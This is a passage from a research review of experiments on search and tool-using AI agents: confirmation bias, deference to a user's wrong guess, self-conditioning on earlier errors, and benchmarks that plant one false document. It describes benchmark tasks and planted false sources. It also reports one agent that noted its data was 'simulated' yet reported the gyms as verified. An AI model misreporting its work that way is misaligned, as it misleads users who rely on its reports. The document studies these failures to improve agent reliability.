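| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
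| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. When they did find it, they nearly always opened it, and Sol never gave the wrong name after doing so. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its results but did not open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax generally opened it but still gave the wrong name. The last column needs some caution, because runs where an agent opens the document may differ from the rest in other ways.

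Susceptibility to one manipulation didn't predict susceptibility to another. Opus 5 wasn't swayed by the user's guess but was 15 points less likely to change strategy after a dead end. The dead end didn't affect MiniMax, which was the model most easily swayed by the order of results. Ranking these models on a single scale of stubbornness would therefore be misleading.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) examined separately whether agents find the right document and whether they open it. It tested two open-weight agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on about 25 questions using real web documents from BrowseComp-Plus, with and without a wrong suggestion in the prompt. When the researchers didn't alter the search results, a gold document appeared somewhere in them in 31–44% of runs. Pagadala and colleagues then put a gold document at the top of the first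 results page in every run. The agents opened a document that settled the question in only 36–46% of these runs, whether or not the prompt contained the wrong suggestion.

Adding the decisive passage to the prompt raised accuracy by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 points for Nemotron, compared with no intervention. In 19 of 51 runs, however, Nemotron still searched until it reached its limit and gave no answer. Xiao and Yu's stages don't include this failure, in which the agent has the passage it needs but never answers.

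*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), a study of agents that run scientific experiments, suggests one reason an agent might keep a hypothesis after reading evidence that refutes it. The models tested could find and interpret the informative results, but couldn't work out what each of their hypotheses predicted about those results. Without that step, an agent can't recognize that a document contradicts its hypothesis. For example, if Kalvane was the curator, the delegation record should name Kalvane. An agent that never draws this inference can read the record without noticing that it conflicts with the hypothesis.

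*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that, in more than 25,000 runs, scientific agents ignored evidence in 68% and revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%. A run without a revision isn't necessarily a failure, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise.

### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two one-line instructions as remedies on six models that had received a wrong guess. The first was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The second was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering.

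| Model | Read both sides: accuracy | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Seek counter-evidence: runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +21.0 | +40.0 | +39.5 |
| GLM-5 | +11.2 | +30.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +16.5 | +30.0 | +34.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +1.5 | +23.0 | +22.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −12.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 |

The instruction to seek counter-evidence recovered nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents it was already reading. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but did worse.

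Xiao and Yu don't explain MiniMax's result, but the wording of the instruction suggests a possible reason. The instruction tells the agent to try to disprove whatever it currently believes. An agent that has already moved from Corvane to Vantiel will therefore look for evidence against Vantiel, and every collection contains three documents that provide it. In Wason's game, a failed test eliminates the guess, but a collection with false records also contains evidence against the truth, and neither instruction tells the agent how to weigh that evidence.

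For the same reason, the gains in the table may overstate the instruction's value in ordinary use. Xiao and Yu tested the instruction only when the user's guess was wrong. They didn't measure whether it worsens results when the user is right or offers no guess, which will be most of the time for many products.

### Deference, or words in the query

These results may show that the agent trusts the user rather than that it has confirmation bias, which would require it to treat the user's guess as its own hypothesis. Xiao and Yu also tested correct guesses, which raised accuracy by between 2 and 30.5 points. Luna's accuracy rose 30.5 points with a correct guess and fell 43.5 with a wrong one, so following the user would raise its accuracy overall if users were right more than 59% of the time.

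Asking the agent to state its own hypothesis before searching had much less effect. Only GLM-5 changed detectably, and it improved. This fits the idea that the user's authority matters more than having a hypothesis, but the test is weak because the people in these collections are fictional. An agent can only make up a name or decline to guess, and probably no document would support an invented name.

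Pagadala and colleagues have better evidence of deference, because they removed searching. They gave four models passages containing the right answer and had the user say "I'm certain the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and a request to confirm it. Accuracy fell by 33 points for Nemotron and 13 for gpt-oss-120b, but by less than four for Qwen3.5 and Gemma. When gpt-oss stopped giving the right answer, it more often declined to answer (34 cases) than agreed with the user (19). Some of those 34 responses may be literal replies to the request, since a model that can't confirm a claim may just report that it can't.

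The losses in finding evidence have a more mechanical explanation. After the wrong guess, the share of queries containing Corvane's name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. The search tool matches keywords, so these queries bring up documents about Corvane. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from the effect of repeating a word. The user had asked the models to check whether Corvane wrote the tables, which is hard to do without searching for the name. Opus 5 also used the name more often (29% of queries, up from 16%) but still found the counter-evidence as often as before.

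*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people searched for "caffeine health risks", although "caffeine health effects" would have given a more balanced picture. They didn't recognise that their queries were biased.

How much this matters outside keyword search is uncertain. In a larger set of runs, on 100 questions, Pagadala and colleagues used a search tool that compares meanings, and a wrong suggestion in the prompt didn't reduce the share of gold documents the agents found. For Nemotron the share rose from 25% to 31%. But these runs didn't include the two models that suffered most in Xiao and Yu's experiment. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) suggests that it does matter. For questions that contained a user's misconception, a standard program for ranking passages by relevance needed ten results to provide as much corrective evidence as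 a specially trained one provided in five. A direct test would be to delete the guessed name from each query before it reaches the search tool. If Luna then found the counter-evidence again, that would indicate that the name in the query caused the loss, rather than the agent's choice of where to look.

### Do similar internal states reveal premature commitment?

Xiao and Yu infer commitment from what an agent does. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for it inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Mehta and Datta ran a ReAct agent, built on Llama-3.1-70B, ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded the hidden state at the fourth step. They compared every pair of runs with cosine similarity:

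$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. Mehta and Datta say the agent has "committed" if the ten runs have similar hidden states by step four.

The more similar a question's states were, the less its runs varied in length afterwards (correlation −0.35). The pattern recurred in two other models and was stronger on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps. Three partial runs were enough to predict fairly well which questions would produce erratic runs.

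However, the measure fails as a sign of harmful commitment on Mehta and Datta's own evidence. Much of the similarity arises because the agent read the same documents in each run. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the hidden states added nothing detectable. On the harder half of the questions, where premature commitment would matter most, the correlation was −0.02. The states were at least as similar on questions that the agent kept getting wrong in the same way (0.93) as on those it usually got right (0.90), so the measure does not distinguish consistent errors from consistent successes.

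Mehta and Datta also tried to produce commitment by telling the agent after the third step to commit to a strategy. They compared this with adding neutral filler text of the same length and with the standard agent.

| | Standard agent | Filler | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at step four | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variation in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy (%) | 92.3 | 90.2 | 90.8 |

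The filler made the hidden states more similar, but the runs became, if anything, less consistent, so similarity can rise just because the runs share more text. Telling the agent to commit made its runs more uniform than the filler did, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Mehta and Datta reserve the word "premature" for cases where settling prevents a useful revision, and they acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction.

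Settling on an action early within a single run isn't necessarily harmful. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) stopped models at various points in their reasoning and made them choose an action. The preferred action typically became fixed about halfway through, nearly always before the model had stated a decision. Earlier changes of preference sometimes improved the decision and sometimes made it worse.

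### Withdrawing a claim and everything built on it

A more direct measure of premature commitment is how often an agent accepts a claim that its own later evidence contradicts. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in a GPT-4o agent that writes research reports, and varied its starting hypothesis. When the agent was given a single hypothesis, 31.7% of the claims it accepted were later invalidated. The share was 24.0% when it started from the most plausible of five competing hypotheses and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. On one benchmark, starting from the least plausible hypothesis also led to reports with fewer of the expected findings (12.9% compared with 17.5%).

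Their remedy, DeepRewind, records the evidence and other claims that each claim rests on. Before the agent accepts a claim, a second model estimates how hard it would be to undo, and a controller can block the claim. If strong contrary evidence turns up later, DeepRewind withdraws the claim and any findings based on it that have no independent support. In the Norwick case, withdrawing Kalvane as curator would automatically remove Meridian Analytics as the answer.

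With DeepRewind, the share of accepted claims that were later invalidated fell from 31.7% to 13.1%, or from 46.4% to 20.2% after the worst start. The reports also improved modestly, containing on average 3.6 points more of the expected findings across four models and two benchmarks. The drop in invalidated claims is mostly evidence for blocking, because a claim still counts as invalidated after the program withdraws it. Withdrawal can lower the figure only by preventing later claims that would have relied on the withdrawn one. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't check the second model's estimates against known answers, so it is unclear how well that model judges which claims are risky.

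## Experiments on the effect of an agent's own earlier errors

A Norwick agent that wrongly names Kalvane as curator will next search for what Kalvane founded. That search can be sensible and still lead to the wrong organization. The error might also make the agent worse at later steps, so that it reads less carefully or picks poorer queries. These two effects are hard to tell apart in the record of a failed run, so researchers separate them by altering the errors in an agent's history while keeping the task the same.

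### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues, whose formula for chain length appeared earlier, designed a task that gives a model the plan and the knowledge it needs, so it only has to carry out the steps. The knowledge is a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word to look up, adds its value to a running total and reports the new total.

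Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. The correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. If a model reports 67 on the second turn and 3 on the third, only the second turn counts as an error, because adding −64 to 67 does give 3. Accuracy per turn therefore measures only new errors.

The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

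A longer context alone could explain the fall in accuracy, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

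Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up the values again, which they could do because every word and value was still in the context. But an agent that has run five searches on Kalvane may have no document about Hollman in its context that would let it start again.

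Two simpler remedies also have limits. Gemma3-12B did better when it saw only its most recent turns, but this relies on the latest total summarizing everything before it. Telling models to recheck their previous total before each step helped the Gemma3 models at first, then made them run out of context sooner. The Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

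Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) retests the same Qwen3 models and adds a comparison with irrelevant text, which the original lacked. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) makes a similar comparison with small models that write code. These models did 6.1 percentage points worse when shown their own failed program than when starting afresh, but a similar amount of code from other, solved tasks did not lower their performance. Length alone therefore can't explain the drop. But the error in the failed program may not be the only cause, since the program may also suggest a wrong approach to the problem.

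### Inherited errors and new ones

Noorain and colleagues measured how much an agent's earlier errors harm its later tool calls. Each tool turns one number into another using a formula the agent never sees. The agent picks the next tool based on whether its current number is odd or even, then passes the number to that tool. The researchers scored every step twice, once after a history of correct calls and once after the agent's own calls.

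On six-step tasks, Llama 3.1 8B got 57.2% of steps right when given a correct history and 17.9% when given its own history, a relative drop of 69%. ALLaM-2-7B fell from 47.5% to 15.0%, a relative drop of 68%. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps, so the test could not measure how an error would have affected it.

The losses of the two small models look like strong evidence that one error breeds others, but most of the effect comes from the scoring. The scorer compares each call with a single correct sequence. Once an agent holds a wrong number, all its later calls count as wrong, however well it applies the rule. Take an agent that gets each step right 47.5% of the time, and count everything after its first error as wrong. Its average over six steps is

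$$\frac{0.475 + 0.475^2 + \cdots + 0.475^6}{6} \approx 0.149$$

or 14.9%, almost exactly ALLaM's 15.0%. The same calculation for Llama gives 21.5%, compared with the measured 17.9%. It assumes that errors have no effect on skill, and it still accounts for all of ALLaM's loss and most of Llama's.

The scoring also makes recovery impossible to observe. Because the formulas are hidden, an agent that has left the correct sequence can return to it only by luck, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per step. Noorain and colleagues still fitted a statistical model to the data and got apparently precise estimates of 0.92 and 0.73 for the severity of an error, although the scoring rule fixes it at exactly 1.

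To correct for this, they rescored the saved responses, judging each call by the number the agent actually held, much as Sinha and colleagues judged each total. Accuracy after an error was then 15% lower for Llama and 32% lower for ALLaM. The margins are wide (2–27% and 7–50%), and ALLaM tended to apply the odd-even rule backwards, so its result may not apply to agents that understand their task. New errors became more common after a mistake, but by far less than the original 68% suggests.

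Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how often agents recover from an error in their first tool call. The harness changed one detail of that call, for example asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. The agent received the wrong result but could notice the problem and call the tool again. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%, so the number of correct answers fell by nearly half. The models were older, such as GPT-4o-mini, and the tools were simulated.

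Gurram's result also depended on the scoring. When a panel of language models graded the same runs, the increase was only 2.5 points. The panel's reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the correct values, so the panel couldn't check whether a plausible temperature came from the right city.

### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

Pagadala and colleagues studied models' own mistakes on real research questions. Four open-weight models answered the BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers replayed its answer to it in a new conversation and supplied passages to read. The models had no search tool in this part of the study, which covered 1,843 model-question pairs.

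The wrong answer appeared as the assistant's hedged guess, as its confident statement ("The answer is ..."), or as the claim of a user who was certain and asked for confirmation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the passages contained the right answer.

| Model | No earlier answer | Confident assistant | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
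| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Nemotron | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

Three of the four models barely changed when their own wrong answer stood in the conversation as a confident statement, but Nemotron lost 16.1 points. With the insistent user described in the previous section, Nemotron lost 32.9 points, and gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed. The confident statement is the cleaner test of the effect of a model's own error, because the insistent version changes the speaker, the wording and the request at once.

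The models were less steady when the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer. Without an earlier answer in the conversation, Gemma declined to answer 383 of these questions. After the confident statement, it gave its old wrong answer to 160 of them and a different wrong answer to another 31. Across all the questions with such passages, the statement lowered Gemma's rate of declining by 32 percentage points. A search agent is in this position for most of a run, because it usually finds relevant documents well before it finds the one with the answer. An early wrong answer could therefore make the agent stop searching too soon, but this experiment could not test that because it had no search tools.

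It is also unclear whether the models favoured these answers because they had produced them themselves, since Pagadala and colleagues did not replay wrong answers from other models for comparison. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, agents behaved much the same whether the prompt described earlier notes as their own or as another assistant's, which suggests that ownership matters little.

### When the agent can search

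In separate runs on 100 questions, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron could search, and each conversation opened with a hedged wrong answer. The share of runs that ended with that answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy changed little, falling from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and rising from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. The agents probably repeated the wrong answer mostly on questions they would have got wrong anyway.

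Qwen3.5 and Nemotron repeated the error for different reasons. None of Nemotron's 21 runs that ended with the old answer had retrieved a gold document. Eight of Qwen3.5's ten such runs had one in their search results, but the model opened it in only three.

Better search results helped less than one might expect. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of gold documents found by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. In the test described in the previous section, placing a gold document first in the opening results raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22 points, even though the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Nemotron's gain of 10 points could be due to chance.

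Putting the decisive passage directly in the prompt worked better, except in the 19 of 51 runs in which Nemotron searched until it reached its limit. The harness then removed the tools and asked for a final answer, but Nemotron returned empty text. In a separate test with the same passages and no search tool, Nemotron answered correctly 89% of the time, compared with about 40% in this experiment.

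The earlier error explains little of this failure. With the decisive passage in the prompt, Nemotron answered 12 of 26 questions correctly when the conversation did not include the wrong answer and 9 of 26 when it did. Better error correction would not have made most of these runs succeed. SLEUTH's message to stop and answer, which arrives before the limit, might have done so, but nobody has tried it on Nemotron.

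### Deleting failed tool calls

If old errors do harm, a harness might help by deleting them. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, tried this with models that solve competition mathematics using a Python interpreter. When Qwen3-8B got a problem wrong, it had made 14.6 failed calls on average, compared with 2.0 when it got one right. The medians were 4 and 1. Harder problems could cause both the failed calls and the wrong answers, so the researchers tested what happened when the harness intervened, using three rules:

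1. Once the model fixes a failing call, the harness deletes the failed attempts and their error messages and keeps the call that worked.
2. If two more turns do not fix it, the harness deletes the whole episode and lets the model try again from the point before the first failure.
3. After two such restarts in a row, the harness tells the model to carry on without the tool.

The table shows the effect of adding the rules one at a time for Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2024 problems.

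| Rules in use | Correct (%) | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 7.7 |
| Rule 1 | 64.5 | 7.4 |
| Rules 1 and 2 | 69.6 | 4.9 |
| All three | 72.7 | 4.2 |

Rule 1 is the most direct test of whether old errors hurt performance, because the model has already solved the problem they caused. It contributed only 2.4 of the 10.6 points, and the rest came from getting the model out of a dead end. Without the rules, at least 5% of runs used all 50 permitted turns on failed or repeated calls, while with them 95% of runs needed ten calls or fewer.

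In these tests, the model did not seem to need to see its failures in order to avoid them, contrary to one objection to deletion. After the model had fixed a syntax error, it made an average of 0.60 further syntax errors without the rules and 0.13 with them. It also made fewer calls with the rules, which gave it fewer chances to err, but the number of calls fell by less than half.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about restarts. When six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, saw a failed call and its error message, their probability of choosing that call again from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect came from the call's text being in the context, regardless of the tool's reply. However, deleting the call and retrying made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as leaving it in, the opposite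 of what one would expect from that finding.

This is because Gumaan's models always wrote the most probable next token, so they produced the same failed call when given the same context. Zhang and colleagues' models sampled at random, so a second attempt could turn out differently. For models that don't sample, Gumaan found that it was better to replace the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, which removed 76% of the increase.

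Gumaan's failed calls were also planted, and the models would rarely have made them on their own. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that when a model was likely to make a mistake anyway, a record of the failure lowers the chance of a repeat but does not eliminate it. The rise to 0.54 is therefore a poor guide to how often agents repeat their own mistakes.

A search rarely fails as clearly as a program does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a harness could treat clearly irrelevant results as failed calls, but they did not test this. This would not catch the Norwick error, because a search for Ilsa Kalvane returns accurate documents about Ilsa Kalvane, with no sign that the search was a mistake.

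### Deleting an error that still has consequences

Deleting an error from the history is riskier when the error has changed something outside the context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this with recent models. It used 319 moments at which an agent filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, had just saved a wrong entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point with one of four versions of the history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

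| History | Correct entries (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1 |
| With a note containing no information | 50.6 |
| With a note naming the error and the correct value | 65.8 |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7 |

In both of the last two versions, the correct value is visible but the plan still contains the wrong one. The honest note helped agents, while the tidied history left them worse off than no edit. One plausible reason is that agents see no need to go back to an entry that looks finished. That can't be the whole explanation, because nearly two-thirds of the loss was in other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain why.

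Of the honest note's 15.2-point gain over the empty note, 11.6 points came from the entry it named. The experiment can't measure how much the original error hurt, because the main comparison has no version in which the error never happened. The histories also came from other models, so the errors in them are not strictly the agents' own.

A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. When a database change had not taken effect, a false report of success cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken effect, a false report of failure cut the share from 49% to 38%, and one of the two models often made the same change twice.

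Searching usually changes nothing outside the agent's context, so a harness can delete a failed search more safely than a failed purchase or booking. For a search agent, the closest equivalent risk comes from summaries. If a harness compresses a long run into "Curator: Ilsa Kalvane, confirmed" and the name is wrong, the summary keeps the error, makes it look settled, and omits the searches that might have raised doubts.

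### Small models, artificial tasks and ordinary runs

Several of these effects shrink as models grow. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, seeing a failed program no longer hurt performance at 7 billion parameters. In Gumaan's tests, larger models copied failed calls less than smaller ones from the same family. Zhang and colleagues' rules added 10.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 but 4.3 for the 14-billion-parameter version, which started with a higher score.

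Self-conditioning is the exception, since increasing model size did not fix it but training models to reason did. Most current agents reason before they act, so Sinha and colleagues' results for models that answer immediately probably overstate the problem in these agents. Still, it is too early to consider the problem solved, because the evidence that reasoning helps comes from one family of models on one arithmetic task. In Noorain and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B still lost 19% of its accuracy on six-step tasks, even though it is much larger than the two models that did worst. That figure comes from only 12 tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes by the assistant or the user lowered performance by 10–62%, depending on the model, and that a model's initial ability did not strongly predict how susceptible it was.

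Artificial tasks can overstate or understate how much earlier errors harm a search agent. An agent cannot recover from a mistake in Noorain and colleagues' number task, whereas a search agent can search again. But a search agent's mistakes also affect what it reads. If it gets a name wrong, its context fills with documents about the wrong person, whereas a wrong total in Sinha and colleagues' task does not change the next word.

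Records of ordinary runs suggest that many errors do not spread to later steps. Duan and colleagues found that agents corrected about half of their errors on websites and desktop programs. In 172 of the 725 corrections, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the error. Duan and colleagues also report that recovering from one error can help an agent with later errors of the same type, which is the opposite of self-conditioning. But agents that recover once may just be more capable or have easier tasks.

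Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. More often, an agent that responded made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the error, so the problem returned in another form.

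## Experiments with contradictory sources

An agent can avoid all of these errors and still find two documents that contradict each other. It then has to choose which one to rely on, or tell the user that it can't. How it should respond depends on what is in conflict.

### Four kinds of conflict

| What disagrees | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| A source and the model's training | A page names an organization's new director, but the model learned the old name | Check the page's date and look for a second source |
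| Two sources | The yearbook names Kalvane as curator of the Norwick Trials, but the delegation record names Hollman | Find out which is wrong, or report both |
| A source and the user's premise | The user asks what Kalvane did after curating the Trials | Correct the premise before answering |
| Records of different dates | A contact list has an old phone number and a current one | Use the current one |

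In all four examples, one side is wrong or out of date. If the agent lacks the evidence to tell which, it should report the disagreement. Other conflicts have no right answer until someone supplies a missing detail. Suppose a user's saved notes show aisle seats on short flights and window seats on long ones, and the user asks for a seat without naming the flight. Searching won't help, so the agent has to ask about the flight or give an answer for each case.

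A newer record is usually better for something that changes, such as a phone number. But for a past event, a record from the time may be better than a later account, as with Xiao and Yu's Tannerholt Meridian Tables, which the later records credit to the wrong author.

### Passages that contradict the model's training

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

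$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. A model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and often gave a third answer. A model trained on news questions gave the original in up to 75% of cases. Larger models had higher ratios, but after training on altered passages, models almost never gave the original answer.

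Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were unconvincing. A text that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument is clearly inconsistent. They instead had ChatGPT write a complete, coherent passage supporting the contrary answer. Given two such passages and none supporting the remembered answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 4% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

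Xie and colleagues asked models questions about named people and things, giving them one passage that supported the model's remembered answer and one that supported a different answer. GPT-4 chose its remembered answer 62–65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so these figures show a moderate bias in GPT-4 and none in ChatGPT, although Xie and colleagues describe the result as a strong confirmation bias. The order of the passages mattered more for some models. Llama2-7B chose its remembered answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came second.

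Both studies examine which side a model takes when sources conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan and colleagues, 2025) used real search results and also assessed whether the model's response suited the type of conflict, according to *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

### One false document among true records

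A search agent chooses what to read, so a false document can also change what it looks for next. *DRNoise*, the July 2026 benchmark behind the theorem about stopping too early, tests this with 100 tasks that each agent attempts twice. In the clean version, the agent searches a collection of true records and unrelated documents from BrowseComp-Plus. The noisy version uses the same collection plus one document that states a wrong answer.

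In one task, the agent must find the supplier that met two conditions: its safety certification was still valid on 31 March 2024, and none of its three shipments that month arrived late. The answer is Brindle Components, and two separate sets of records lead to it. In one set, a vendor directory gives Brindle the code V-73, and other records list certificates, shipments and arrival times. In the other, an accounts table links Brindle to account AC-204, and further records cover certification and punctuality at the gate. No single record shows that Brindle met both conditions, so the agent has to match the codes and compare the times. The false document, a review in an invented trade publication called ProcurementPulse, names Orison Fabrication outright as the supplier that met both.

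The table gives averages over three runs. The last column includes only tasks the agent solved in the clean version, and gives the share of these for which it gave the planted answer in the noisy version.

| Model | Clean: correct (%) | Noisy: correct (%) | Switched to the planted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
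| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

The four stronger models lost between 66 and 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it had solved few tasks to begin with. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a different research agent, MiroFlow, so the harness doesn't explain the losses. With a keyword search tool, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 clean tasks and switched to the planted answer on all 23.

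Trusting such a document may not be a bad strategy in general. GPT-5.4 gets about 82% of these tasks right from the records, so accepting summaries that are right more than 82% of the time would improve its average accuracy and require fewer searches. In the main experiment the summary is always false, so the results measure the harm from trusting a false summary, but not how often summaries on the open web would be false. There is also no comparison with people using the same search tool.

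### Why GPT-5.4 accepted the false answer

In one run of GPT-5.4 that the researchers examined more closely, the false document cut the number of correct answers from 81 to 12. The agent made 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records for 16 tasks instead of 45. Yet in all 100 noisy tasks, it retrieved at least one true record along with the false document.

The agent didn't always need a complete set, however. It solved 81 clean tasks but found a complete set for only 45, perhaps because it could combine records from both sets. The drop from 45 to 16 is evidence that it checked less, but an agent with an incomplete set may still have had enough information to reject the false answer.

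Individual runs show both problems. On a task about the code name of an experiment, the agent stopped after two searches, with records that fitted both the true name, Blue Heron, and the planted one, Silver Larch. On a task that asked for a branch whose storage battery was online, the agent answered Brookmere even though it had retrieved a record listing that branch's battery as under maintenance. In a third run, on a different supplier task (the one about April shipments mentioned in an earlier section), the agent had found everything it needed to name the right company, Palisade Coatings, but answered Rook Machining. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so they don't show which problem is more common.

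Changing one part of the noisy version at a time gives a better idea of what mattered.

| Noisy version | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 |
| A report stating the true answer replaces one set of records | 63 |
| All records supplied at the start, with no searching | 91 |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 |
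| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 |

The forum post influenced GPT-5.4 less than the trade review did, but the post was also worded more hesitantly, so the tone may have mattered as much as the source. An official audit report influenced the model no more than the trade review did.

Making the right answer easier to find helped far more. Accuracy rose to 63 when one document stated the right answer as plainly as the false document stated the wrong one. Given all the records at once, GPT-5.4 got 100 tasks right without the false document and 91 with it. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched to the planted answer while searching, so in most cases the model could resolve the conflict once it had the evidence. Supplying everything at once both gives the model more records and puts them side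 by side, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### Why the best instruction isn't a fair test

The general instruction was for the agent to make sure that its documents supported the answer and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible answer. This raised accuracy from 12 to 28, so most of the loss in accuracy remained. One likely reason is that the false document does support the wrong answer, because it states that answer outright.

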